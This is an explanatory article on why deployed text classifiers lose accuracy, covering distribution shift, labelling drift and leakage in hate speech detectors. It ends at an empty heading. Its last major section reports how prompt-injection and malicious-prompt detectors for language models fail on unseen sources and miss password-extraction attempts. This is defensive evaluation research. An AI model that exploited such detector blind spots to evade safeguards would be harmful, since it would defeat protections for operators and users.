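# Why text classifiers lose accuracy after deployment, and how to tell distribution shift from other causes

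## What a 94% training score measures and what can change after deployment

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, and social media companies use them to find abusive posts. Developers usually build one with supervised machine learning, in which people label a collection of texts by hand and software adjusts a model until its answers mostly match those labels. In daily use, the classifier often makes more mistakes than its developers expected from its score. A common explanation is distribution shift, where the texts or their correct labels in use differ from those in training. But a misleading score, a software fault or a change in how people label can have the same effect, and each needs a different fix.

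A telephone company might want to route customer messages automatically. Its staff label 10,000 old messages as "billing", "fault", "cancellation" or "other". A model computes with numbers, so software first turns each message into a fixed-length list of numbers. *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (Garcia, Abilio and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual ways of doing this, which range from word frequencies to the output of a pre-trained language model such as BERT. The model has adjustable values called parameters. Training changes them step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answer is from the label.

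Write x for a message and y for its label. The developers would like a low average loss over every message the company might receive. Nobody has all those messages, so training lowers the average over the n labelled examples instead:

(1/n) × [loss(x₁, y₁) + loss(x₂, y₂) + … + loss(xₙ, yₙ)]

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) calls the first average the expected risk and the second the empirical risk. A 94% training score measures the model's performance only on the texts it was trained on.

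### Three accuracies

Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the examples the model was trained on. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on labelled examples kept out of training, usually from the same collection. Production accuracy is the share of correct answers on the text the deployed classifier receives. Estimating it requires labelling a random sample of that text. A sample of messages that customers later complained about would make the estimate too low, because it would contain too many of the classifier's mistakes.

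Training accuracy is weak evidence of production accuracy because a large model can memorise its examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), an image network reached 95.20% training accuracy on a million images with random labels from 1,000 categories. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that such a model should do no better than guessing on new examples. With 1,000 categories, guessing is right 0.1% of the time.

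Held-out accuracy removes this problem if the held-out examples are truly separate from the training examples. But it still measures performance on messages from the same source and period, labelled by the same staff. *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), a note for a Stanford course, explains that this is rarely enough because training data seldom matches real traffic even on the first day, and real traffic keeps changing after that.

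The three scores are most useful when compared together. Suppose the telephone company's classifier scores 94% in training, 85% on held-out messages and 83% in production. Only two of the eleven points between training and production can be due to deployment, because the classifier was already nine points less accurate on held-out messages before launch. A manager who compares only the training and production scores would mistake all eleven points for a loss after launch.

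### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Accuracy can hide failure on a rare class, so many studies report other measures. Suppose a simpler classifier decides only whether a message is a cancellation. Out of 1,000 messages, 50 are cancellations, and the classifier flags 60, of which 40 are cancellations.

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are cancellations, here 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of cancellations that the classifier flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73. Accuracy is 97%, because the classifier makes only 30 mistakes on 1,000 messages. A program that never flagged anything would reach 95% accuracy with a recall of zero. With several classes, researchers often compute F1 for each class and take the plain average, called macro F1.

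Most classifiers produce a score for each text, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated without the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen cancellation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen message of another kind. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

An F1 of 0.94 and an accuracy of 94% are therefore different results, and neither converts into the other without the underlying counts.

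### How the distribution of texts and labels can change

Statisticians describe a stream of labelled messages by its joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting message x together with label y. Distribution shift is any difference between this joint distribution in training and in use. The joint distribution splits into factors in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x|y)

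P(x) is the mix of texts, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label for a given text. P(y) is the proportion of each class, and P(x|y) is the mix of texts within a class. The three standard kinds of shift come from changing one factor at a time.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, if the telephone company starts selling smart watches, "my watch won't switch on" is a new kind of message, but it is plainly a fault report.

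In label shift, the frequency of each class, P(y), changes while the distribution of texts within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. For example, if many two-year contracts run out in the same month, cancellations may rise from 5% to 20% of messages, even though customers word them as they did before.

In concept shift, P(y|x) changes. For example, "My card isn't working" refers to a SIM card and is labeled as a fault until the company launches a payment card, after which the same message usually belongs to billing.

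González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, worked out what each of these implies for the other quantities:

| Shift | P(x), mix of texts | P(y), class proportions | P(x given y), texts within a class | P(y given x), label for a text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | changes | may change | changes | same |
| Label shift | changes | changes | same | changes |
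| Concept shift | same | changes | changes | changes |

The last cell for label shift follows from Bayes' rule, even though the definition of a cancellation hasn't changed. Suppose the bare message "please stop" makes up 1% of cancellations and 0.1% of all other messages. When cancellations are 5% of traffic, the probability that "please stop" is a cancellation is 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.00095), or 34%. When they are 20% of traffic, the probability is 71%, so the best guess for this message changes to "cancellation" even though customers word each type of message as they did before.

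Label shift also changes the scores, raising some and lowering others. If cancellations rise from 5% to 20% of messages in the earlier example, the classifier's recall stays at 80%, the share of other messages it wrongly flags stays at about 2%, and AUC stays the same, because all three depend only on P(x|y). Accuracy falls from 97% to 94%, while precision rises from 67% to about 90% and F1 from 0.73 to 0.85. Anyone comparing scores across two periods or datasets therefore needs to know the class proportions in each.

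Developers often create label shift before launch. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, gives the example of a spam filter whose training set is half spam, when only 10% of real email is spam.

The effect of covariate shift on accuracy is harder to predict from a formula. The right answers have not changed, but the model only approximates them, and does so best where it had many examples. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) separates two situations. In the first, traffic concentrates on part of the range that training covered, which can raise accuracy if the classifier is good at that part. In the second, messages arrive from a region that training never covered, as with the watches, and nothing in the training data constrains the model's answers there. Reweighting the old examples to resemble the new traffic, a standard correction for covariate shift, cannot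 help in the second situation. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that the weight for such a text would have to be infinite.

The three kinds of shift are less distinct than their definitions suggest. If every text has exactly one possible label, covariate shift and label shift can hold at once, as *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out. González and colleagues avoid this overlap by adding the assumption that P(x|y) changes under covariate shift. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone are not enough to tell the two apart, so the choice requires some knowledge of how the texts come about. The textbook chapter's rule of thumb is to assume label shift where the label causes the text and covariate shift where the text causes the label. A customer writes a message because they want to cancel,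 so label shift is the natural first guess for the telephone company. A moderator judges a post after it is written, so covariate shift is the more natural guess there.

Real shifts usually involve changes in both P(x) and P(y|x). *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists simultaneous change as its own category, and Raschka describes how a spam filter from 2020 would face both changes in 2023, with new styles of phishing and perhaps a new idea of what counts as spam. The distinction still matters when choosing a fix. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) recommends retraining when P(y|x) changes, but reweighting or collecting data when only P(x) does. Oda argues that retraining when only P(x) changes wastes labels and can make the model's predicted probabilities less reliable.

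### Conflicting names

"Concept drift" has at least two meanings. Garcia and colleagues use it for any change in the joint distribution of texts (x) and labels (y), as does *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026). Both call a change in P(y|x) "real" drift and a change in P(x) alone "virtual" drift. In *Time to Retrain?* (2024), Pham, Premkumar and colleagues reserve "concept drift" for a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays fixed, and complain that the looser usage causes much confusion. This confusion matters in practice because, they found, many methods described as concept drift detectors monitor only P(x), and so cannot detect a change in labels when the distribution of texts stays the same.

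The terminology for label shift is also inconsistent. González and colleagues list several other names for it, including "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "global drift". *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses "label shift" for a change in P(y|x), which most other authors call concept shift. Raschka uses the term in its usual sense but writes p(y|x) where the definition needs p(x|y). It is safest to ignore the name and check which factor an author holds fixed.

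### When the labeller changes

Label shift is also easy to confuse with labelling drift, in which the people, guidelines or scoring model that assign the labels change, so the same text gets a different label. The terms for the two have become similar. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) pairs "label shift" in one research field with "label drift" in another as two versions of a labelling problem, and discusses how well human annotators perform under "label drift".

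*Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) calls labelling drift "annotation drift" and mentions staff turnover and altered procedures as causes. *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of medical texts in which annotators marked words by type, documents a change in procedure. Annotators did not mark "died" and "death" as complications of a disease under the first guideline, but did under the final one. A model trained on the first set of labels would score lower on the second, even though the texts had not changed.

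One person's labels can also drift while the guideline stays the same. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), annotators marked whether they found sentences from research papers annoying. One annotator labelled two batches on different days, and the share of sentences from a group of recent papers marked "annoying" rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. The sentences came in random order, so a change in the writing is unlikely to explain the rise. Repeated sentences give weaker evidence of drift. The annotator saw 80 sentences twice without being told, and changed two labels to "annoying" and none from it, which is too few changes to rule out chance.

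If those sentences had been customer messages, a manager would have seen one class's share nearly double and might well have diagnosed label shift. An old message labelled again today gets its old label under label shift, but may not under labelling drift.

Labelling drift looks most like concept shift in the data because both change the recorded P(y|x), and Michel counts mismatched annotators as a source of concept shift. Distinguishing them is useful in diagnosis because they need different responses. Concept shift makes the classifier wrong, so it needs new training data, whereas after labelling drift the classifier may be as correct as before, and the company has to decide which set of labels it wants.

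### Possible causes of a fall

A fall from the training score to the production score can come from any of the following causes, and from several at once.

| Cause | What changed | Distribution shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a small sample | Nothing; the labelled sample happened to contain more hard texts | No |
| Overfitting | Nothing; the model fits its training texts much better than any new ones | No |
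| Data leakage | Nothing; information from the test texts reached the model in training and inflated the test score | No |
| Software fault | The input that reaches the model, while people write as before | No, though it can look like one |
| Labelling drift | The people, guidelines or scoring model that assign the labels | Only in the recorded labels |
| Changed class proportions | The share of each class | Yes: label shift, if texts within each class stay alike |
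| New topics | The mix of texts | Yes: covariate shift, if the old labelling rule still applies |
| Domain change | The source, genre or community of the texts | Yes: covariate shift, often with concept shift |
| Changed meaning | The correct label for the same words | Yes: concept shift |

Sampling error is larger than many people expect. If a classifier's true production accuracy is 90% and the company labels 100 random messages, the accuracy estimate has a standard error of three percentage points, and about one estimate in twenty will fall outside 84–96%. With 1,000 messages, the range narrows to roughly 88–92%.

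Domain change and changed meaning are not always easy to separate. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* acknowledges that "domain" has no precise definition and gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. Meanings also change over time within one community. Garcia and colleagues cite the word "awful", which was associated with "majestic" and "solemn" in the 1850s and with "terrible" by the 1900s, and they report studies that found such changes within weeks or even hours on social media.

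A company can also change its list of classes. If the telephone company splits "fault" into "network fault" and "device fault", the old model cannot predict either new class, so someone has to relabel the data and retrain the model.

Engineers suspect software faults less often than they should. *data distribution shifts and monitoring* reports that two Google engineers, Daniel Papasian and Todd Underwood, reviewed 96 failures of a large machine learning system over 15 years and traced 60 of them to causes not directly related to machine learning. It also says that a large share of the apparent data shifts on monitoring dashboards come from internal errors, such as a bug in the data pipeline or the wrong version of a model. An engineer can often check for these errors in an afternoon without labelling any new messages.

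## A hate speech detector with a reported 94% F1

Developers can also check for a misleading score using only the old labelled data. For example, Badjatiya and colleagues reported an F1 of 93% for a hate speech detector in 2017, and Agrawal and Awekar reported 94% for another in 2018. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, planned to test both detectors on other tweets, but when they read the code they found faults in how the two teams had measured their scores.

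Both teams had used a collection of about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled as racist, sexist or neither. Some of the tweets had disappeared from Twitter by late 2018, but Arango and colleagues recovered 14,949, of which 4,839 were hateful. They first ran each method exactly as its developers had and got macro F1 scores of 93.1 and 94.5 out of 100, almost identical to the published results. Then they corrected one fault in each method.

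### Test labels in the features

The detector by Badjatiya and colleagues works in two stages. In the first, a neural network learns to predict the labels of tweets, and in doing so it learns a list of 200 numbers, called an embedding, for each word. The second stage averages the embeddings of a tweet's words and passes the average to a set of decision trees, which make the final prediction.

The team kept the test tweets out of the second stage but not the first, so the network learned its embeddings from all the tweets and their labels, including the test set. Suppose an unusual surname appears in only one tweet, which is racist and in the test set. The network can give that surname an embedding typical of racist tweets, and the trees may then classify the tweet correctly even though they never trained on it.

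Arango and colleagues corrected only this step, so that the embeddings came from the training tweets alone. Macro F1 fell from 93.1 to 73.1, and recall on sexist tweets fell from 87.5% to 47.8%.

### Copies on both sides of the split

Agrawal and Awekar made a different mistake. They duplicated hateful tweets before splitting the data. These tweets were a minority in the collection, so the researchers repeated each one until it appeared three times. This common technique, called oversampling, is harmless if developers apply it only to the training set.

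A small example shows how much this matters. Take 1,000 tweets, 100 of them hateful. Tripling the hateful ones gives 300 hateful copies and 1,200 tweets in all. Now put a random 15% in the test set. On average, the copies land as follows:

| Where the three copies of a tweet land | Hateful tweets | Copies in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| All three in training | 61 | 0 |
| Two in training, one in the test set | 33 | 33 |
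| One in training, two in the test set | 6 | 11 |
| All three in the test set | 0.3 | 1 |

The test set contains 45 copies of hateful tweets, and 44 of them also appear in the training set. A program that flagged only exact matches to hateful training tweets would reach 98% recall with no false positives, but it would miss every hateful tweet that was not in the training set.

Arango and colleagues give a similar illustration but arrive at a much lower score for such a program, an average F1 of 66%, because they use 38% as its recall. That figure is the share of distinct hateful tweets with copies in both the training and test sets (33 + 6 of 100 in the table). Recall depends instead on the copies in the test set, and nearly all of those also have a copy in the training set, so the fault is worse than their illustration suggests.

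Splitting the data first and copying only the training tweets lowered macro F1 from 94.5 to 79.6. Part of that drop may be due to class proportions rather than memorised copies, because tripling the hateful tweets had also raised their share of the test data from 32% to 59%, and a higher share raises precision and F1, as in label shift. But recall on sexist tweets also fell, from 97.0% to 77.4%, and class proportions cannot explain that because recall does not depend on them.

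Researchers still make this mistake. Hammad and Rababah (2026), in *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, studied classifiers that sort long Reddit posts by mental health community. A common procedure cuts each post into chunks and oversamples the rare classes before the split, so chunks of one post can fall on both sides. They compared it with a procedure that splits whole posts first:

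| Model | Macro F1, split last | Macro F1, split first |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 96.0 | 67.0 |
| Linear support vector machine | 83.4 | 63.3 |
| Logistic regression | 68.6 | 65.8 |

The leak inflated all three scores by very different amounts. XGBoost scored 27 points higher than logistic regression before the correction and about one point higher afterwards. A developer who used the first column to choose a model would have selected mainly for the ability to memorise.

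### Two prolific authors

The Waseem and Hovy collection still had a problem after the code was corrected, because two users had written 65% of its hateful tweets. One had written 96% of the racist tweets, and the other had written 44% of the sexist ones. Arango and colleagues calculate that a program that could only recognise these two users would score about 87% F1.

A random split puts tweets by both users in the training set and the test set. A model can then score well by learning their favourite topics and turns of phrase, which helps little in detecting hate speech by anyone else. To prevent this, Arango and colleagues split the tweets so that no user appeared in both sets. Macro F1 fell to 43.9 for the first detector and 34.9 for the second, which found only 3.5% of the hateful tweets.

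Those two figures probably overstate the effect. Arango and colleagues merged racist and sexist tweets into one class, so the scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. They also built the three partitions by hand around the most prolific users. In two of them, hateful tweets made up 59% and 66% of the test set but about 27% of the training set.

Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, ran a cleaner comparison. They tested the corrected version of the first detector on three collections with ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn. They did this once splitting the tweets at random and once splitting them by user.

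| Collection | Macro F1, split by tweet | Macro F1, split by user |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 80.3 | 61.1 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 69.9 | 68.8 |
| Mixture of the two, with a limit on tweets per user | 82.0 | 75.7 |

By then nearly all the racist tweets were gone from Twitter, so the first row covers only sexist and neutral tweets. The score still fell by 19 points. It barely changed in the second collection, where the 1,118 hateful tweets came from 566 users, or about two each, so a classifier could gain little from recognising an author.

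Recognising authors can be legitimate, because a platform knows who wrote each post and someone who has posted abuse before may well do so again. Chaudhry and Lease accept this, and they tested a version of the detector that also took each author's 20 latest tweets as input. They object to random splits because these provide author history only for users who happen to have tweets in the training set. If most posts in production will come from new authors, the split by user gives the more realistic estimate.

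### Scores on another collection

Arango and colleagues also trained both detectors on the whole Waseem and Hovy collection and tested them on 9,000 tweets from a 2019 SemEval competition on hate speech against immigrants and women. Macro F1 was 47.5 and 47.2. The detectors found about 13% of the hateful tweets, and their accuracy was 61% and 60%, compared with 58% for a program that never flagged anything.

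Low scores on new collections were common at the time. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a review by Yin and Zubiaga (2021), describes older models that lost more than 30 points of macro F1 on a different collection. It also describes a study in which BERT, a newer language model, lost 2 to 30 points. Several causes contribute to such losses. The new tweets have different authors and topics, and the people who labelled them may have defined hate speech differently.

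Arango and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the few prolific users. To test this, they limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from the Davidson collection. When no user had tweets in both the training and test sets, the detectors scored 78.4 and 75.8. On the SemEval tweets they scored 51.6 and 54.1, up four and seven points.

That is weak support for their explanation. Accuracy on SemEval fell, to 52% and 56%, because the retrained detectors flagged many more harmless tweets. F1 on the hateful class rose from about 21 to 53 and 62, but a program that flagged every tweet would have scored 59. The new training data also differed in more than who wrote the tweets. Yin and Zubiaga cite a comparison in which the hate speech in the Davidson collection was much more similar to SemEval's than Waseem and Hovy's was, so some of the improvement may have come from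 labellers using a more similar definition of hateful.

Even with the better-mixed collection, scores on its own test set and on SemEval differed by more than 20 points. None of the corrections explains that gap, so distribution shift or a difference in labelling is still a plausible cause.

### Memorising random labels

A high training score would not have warned anyone about these faults, because a network that memorises random labels gets one too. Besides the million-image test described earlier, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* includes a direct comparison on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The researchers trained the same network once with the true labels and once with random ones:

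| Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 86% |
| Random | 100% | 10% |

Guessing is right 10% of the time, so the second network had learned nothing that applied to new photographs. With about 1.6 million parameters, it could fit each training photograph separately, using details that distinguished that photograph from the rest.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a paper on the theory of generalisation, stresses that the networks in this experiment, which can memorise random labels, also do well on new data when the labels are real. The experiment therefore does not show that a perfect training score is a bad sign. Memorising is often harmless, but it becomes a problem for evaluation when test texts have copies in the training set, because remembering them raises the model's score.

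Developers can use the same experiment to check their own software. They shuffle the labels among the distinct texts, then run every later step as usual, including any copying and feature building. The held-out score should be no better than guessing. With the faulty code of either hate speech detector, it would probably be much better, because the random labels of test tweets would leak into training as the real ones did. The check would not reveal the problem of prolific authors, because shuffling breaks the link between an author and a label.

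### Finding duplicates and near-duplicates

Many collections contain repeated texts that no developer added. People repost jokes, companies send form letters, and customers paste the same complaint twice. Exact repeats are easy to find by converting everything to lower case, removing punctuation and extra spaces, and looking for identical strings. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), on software that sorts purchases into categories, applied this check to two collections of purchase records. After a random split, 60.7% and 61.2% of the test rows had text that also appeared in the training set.

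A common way to find near-duplicates is to split each text into overlapping windows of five words and compute the Jaccard similarity of each pair of texts. This is the number of windows the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct windows across both. "My broadband has been down since Monday morning" has four windows. Changing "morning" to "evening" leaves three shared windows out of five distinct ones, a similarity of 0.6. In a 100-word message, changing only the last word would leave a similarity of 0.98. A threshold that works for long posts can therefore miss obvious near-duplicates among tweets, where shorter windows or a lower threshold work better.

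Comparing every pair of texts takes too long in a large collection. MinHash replaces each text with a short signature, for example 128 numbers. Each number is the smallest value that a different hash function produces from any of the text's windows. The share of positions where two signatures agree estimates the Jaccard similarity, and an index of the signatures can quickly find texts that are likely to match.

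*Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) applied this MinHash check to 262,276 Reddit records with a threshold of 0.8. In a random split, the check flagged 29.1% of the test records. But 113,081 of the records were artificial variants of real posts, made by swapping synonyms and deleting words to enlarge the rare classes. When the researchers matched each variant to its most likely original, 50.2% of the test records had a related record in the training set. Among the test records that the check had not flagged, 30.0% did.

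They then split the original posts and put each variant in the same set as its original. In the new test set, MinHash flagged only 0.4% of posts. A second check compared sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a whole text as a list of numbers, and flagged 94 posts that MinHash had missed. Most teams could avoid this investigation by recording which original each variant came from.

Duplicates do not always inflate the score by much. In the comparison by Hammad and Rababah, the leak added less than three points to logistic regression's score. Repeats can also be a normal part of the data. An office that bought printer paper last month will buy it again, and a classifier that remembers the right category is working as intended. In such cases it helps to report one score for texts that repeat training examples and another for texts that do not.

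### Rescoring the old data

These cases suggest tests that a company can run on its old labelled data before blaming distribution shift. The quickest is to remove every test text that has a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set and score the existing model again. If the test texts also influenced the features, the developers have to rebuild the features from the training set alone and retrain the model.

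The next test is a split by author, which usually means training a new model. Utsa (2026), in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, describes grouping 286,994 Reddit posts by user, assigning 70% of the users to training and the rest to validation and testing, and checking that no user appears in two groups. This is often difficult because user information is incomplete or unavailable. Half of Utsa's posts lacked consistent user identifiers, so the check is less certain for them. The SemEval organisers declined to give Arango and colleagues any user information, citing privacy and arguing that hate speech detection should focus on language. A company can usually avoid this problem because it has its own customers' account numbers. If its texts come from several sources, it can also hold out whole sources for testing.

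Any drop in these tests occurs on old data, so the problem existed before deployment and distribution shift isn't needed to explain it. Suppose a company had launched Agrawal and Awekar's detector because of its 94.5 score, then measured a macro F1 of 75 on its own traffic. Splitting the data before copying examples lowers the old score to 79.6. That accounts for about 15 of the 19.5 missing points, leaving fewer than five for shift or some other cause.

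To split the data by date, the developers train on the oldest texts and test on the newest. They compare the score with one from a random split of the same size, after removing duplicates from both splits. If the score is clearly lower on the newest texts, the language, the topics or the labelling had probably begun to change while the company was collecting its data. That may be a real shift, but the company could have measured it before launch.

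## Malicious-prompt detectors tested on sources they had not seen

A company that collected its texts from several sources can use leave-one-source-out testing, which means training on all the sources but one, testing on that one, and repeating this for each source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this method to classifiers that detect malicious prompts and found that ordinary held-out tests had made them look much better than they were.

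A prompt is the text that a language model such as Llama responds to. Some prompts ask for help with something harmful. Others, called prompt injections, contain text meant to override the instructions of the company running the model. Many companies use a classifier to block both kinds before they reach the model.

Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a collection of 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin then trained a logistic regression to detect malicious prompts from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which are the numbers each layer of the language model computes as it processes a prompt. The regression takes the 4,096 activations from the last layer at the end of each prompt, multiplies each by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the prompt is malicious.

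| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Held-out test sets | 0.997 |
| One whole source left out at a time | 0.912 |

The first two tests agree because both use test prompts from the same sources as the training prompts. For the third, Fomin merged one very small source into a similar one and trained 17 classifiers, leaving a different source out of the training data each time. An AUC of 0.996 means that a malicious prompt scores lower than a benign one in 4 of every 1,000 random pairs, compared with 88 at an AUC of 0.912.

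Fomin repeated the experiment with activations from three other language models. Their cross-validation AUCs were all 0.998 or 0.999, but with whole sources left out they ranged from 0.829 to 0.920. Across the four models, the loss was between 8 and 17 points. Results on single sources varied far more. One source contains 1,054 malicious prompts for models that operate other software. The classifiers built on Llama and on the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, had almost the same cross-validation score. Without having trained on this source, the Llama classifier detected 98.9% of its prompts and the Qwen classifier detected none.

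Six of the sources came with an official test set, so Fomin could compare accuracy on the same source with and without its prompts in training:

| Source | Share malicious | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
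| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies in each row come from different samples of the source. Chance alone could explain the gap for deepset, whose test set has only 116 prompts, but it could not explain the four large gaps.

Fomin's overall AUC may exaggerate the loss a little because it pools scores from 17 different classifiers. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, showed that such pooling can bias AUC downwards. Leaving out malicious examples makes that class rarer in training, so the classifier tends to give lower scores to the malicious examples it is then tested on. In their simulations with random data, where AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23 when they left out one example at a time. The effect was weaker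 when they left out larger groups. Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight in training, however, which should remove much of the bias. The accuracies in the table do not involve pooling.

### Recognising the source instead of the attack

Fomin's main explanation starts from how the collection was put together. Six of the 17 sources contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so anything that identifies one of those eleven sources also gives the label. Given the collection's class proportions, a program that recognised each prompt's source and always answered with that source's more common label would be right about 90% of the time. It would be useless on a new source, because it would use no information about attacks themselves.

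For example, the classifier wrongly flagged 17% of the emails in the enron source, which consists of ordinary business emails, when it had not trained on them. Two other sources also contain emails, one entirely malicious and the other 95% malicious. Without enron, nearly every email in the training set is malicious, so the classifier may have learned to treat emails as suspicious. When enron is included, the classifier can learn what distinguishes its emails from the others.

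To check that the activations contain enough information to identify a prompt's source, Fomin trained a second classifier to predict which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. Accuracy was 96.6% when the classifier instead used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because a single feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as role-play or text in a foreign language.

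A classifier that could identify the source need not be doing so. Fomin therefore looked for individual features that predict the label only because of a particular source. The report calls such a feature a shortcut: it predicts the label in the training collection but not in general. Fomin's measure, coefficient retention, compares a feature's coefficient in the full classifier with its coefficient after each source is left out. If wⱼ is the coefficient of feature j with all sources in training, and wⱼ(without i) is its coefficient without source i, then

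rⱼ = the smallest value of wⱼ(without i) / wⱼ over all sources i

A retention near 1 means that the feature matters about as much whichever source is left out. One feature had a retention of 0.03, meaning that its coefficient without the jayavibhav source was only 3% of its value with all the sources. This feature looks like a good sign of an attack because it was active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones.

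Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients (28%) were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) were on another model, Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

Low retention also does not prove that a feature is a shortcut. If a real sign of an attack appears mostly in one source, its coefficient will fall when that source is left out. When Fomin removed the 14 features labeled shortcuts from the Llama classifier, AUC changed by only 0.1 points because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

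Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *False Sense of Security*. They trained similar classifiers, each on one malicious and one benign source, and accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two sources was above 98%. On AdvBench, a source not used in training, classifiers built on Llama-3.1-8B detected only 15% of the harmful requests when trained on one malicious source and 42% when trained on another.

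To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same sentence structure. The classifiers still flagged between 63% and 92% of them. When the researchers also changed the wording, the classifiers flagged at most 17%. The classifiers had evidently relied on how the requests were phrased. However, the data came from only two sources, each with a single label, so a shortcut was even more useful there than in Fomin's larger mixture.

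### Remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and the last on Gemma, and measured how each changed overall accuracy on left-out sources:

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Train a network so that another model cannot predict the source from its features | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the source | −1.75 |
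| Weight prompts by the inverse of their source's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of their source's size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The second remedy had large effects that mostly cancelled out across sources. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one source and fell by 34 on another. Removing 16 random directions instead made almost no difference, so the directions that identify a source must also carry information about whether a prompt is malicious. Many of the sources specialise in one kind of attack, so removing everything specific to a source also removes some real signs of attacks.

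Fomin describes the tuning of these remedies as limited, so a better-tuned version of one might still work. The remedies also all reuse the same training prompts. Adding new prompts helped only partly in an experiment in Shire and Kim's *PIDS-Bench* (2026). Their detector had a held-out F1 above 0.98 but flagged about a third of the harmless prompts on security topics that they took from outside collections. After they added harmless, attack-like prompts to the training set, the detector raised almost no false alarms on similar test prompts but still raised many on prompts from the outside collections. Shire and Kim chose difficult test prompts, so a third is not an estimate of the false alarm rate in production.

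### Different definitions of malicious

Besides shortcuts and unfamiliar text, differences in how the sources define "malicious" could also explain Fomin's result. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) used three of the same sources in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* and noticed that the label has two meanings. It marks requests for something harmful in AdvBench, but prompt injections in deepset and safeguard. A request for harmful information that doesn't try to override any instructions is therefore malicious by the first definition but not necessarily by the second.

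If so, part of the gap is concept shift. A classifier could apply the training sources' definition perfectly and still lose accuracy on the held-out source.

Fomin's tests of existing detectors show how much a detector's score can depend on which prompts count as malicious. A detector from ProtectAI, trained on prompt injections, caught none of the harmful requests that contained no injection. Those requests were outside its task, so its score of zero is little indication of how well it detects injections. LlamaGuard, built to recognise harmful content, caught 97% of the same requests but only 15% of the attempts to extract a secret password.

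This may partly explain the largest gap in Fomin's table. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists jayavibhav among the datasets to use with caution, because some prompts labelled benign may still lead a model to produce toxic answers. Other sources might well have labelled those prompts malicious. Random labelling errors are a less likely explanation, since they would also have lowered the classifier's 94.5% accuracy when jayavibhav was in the training set.

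However, different definitions do not always cause a large loss. Safeguard, which labels prompt injections rather than harmful requests, had the smallest gap of the six. Different definitions also cannot easily explain the results of Wang and colleagues, whose classifiers flagged requests that had become harmless by any definition. Fomin's gap is probably a mixture of domain change and concept shift, but the published scores do not show how much each contributes.

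### A test set rebuilt with the labelling held fixed

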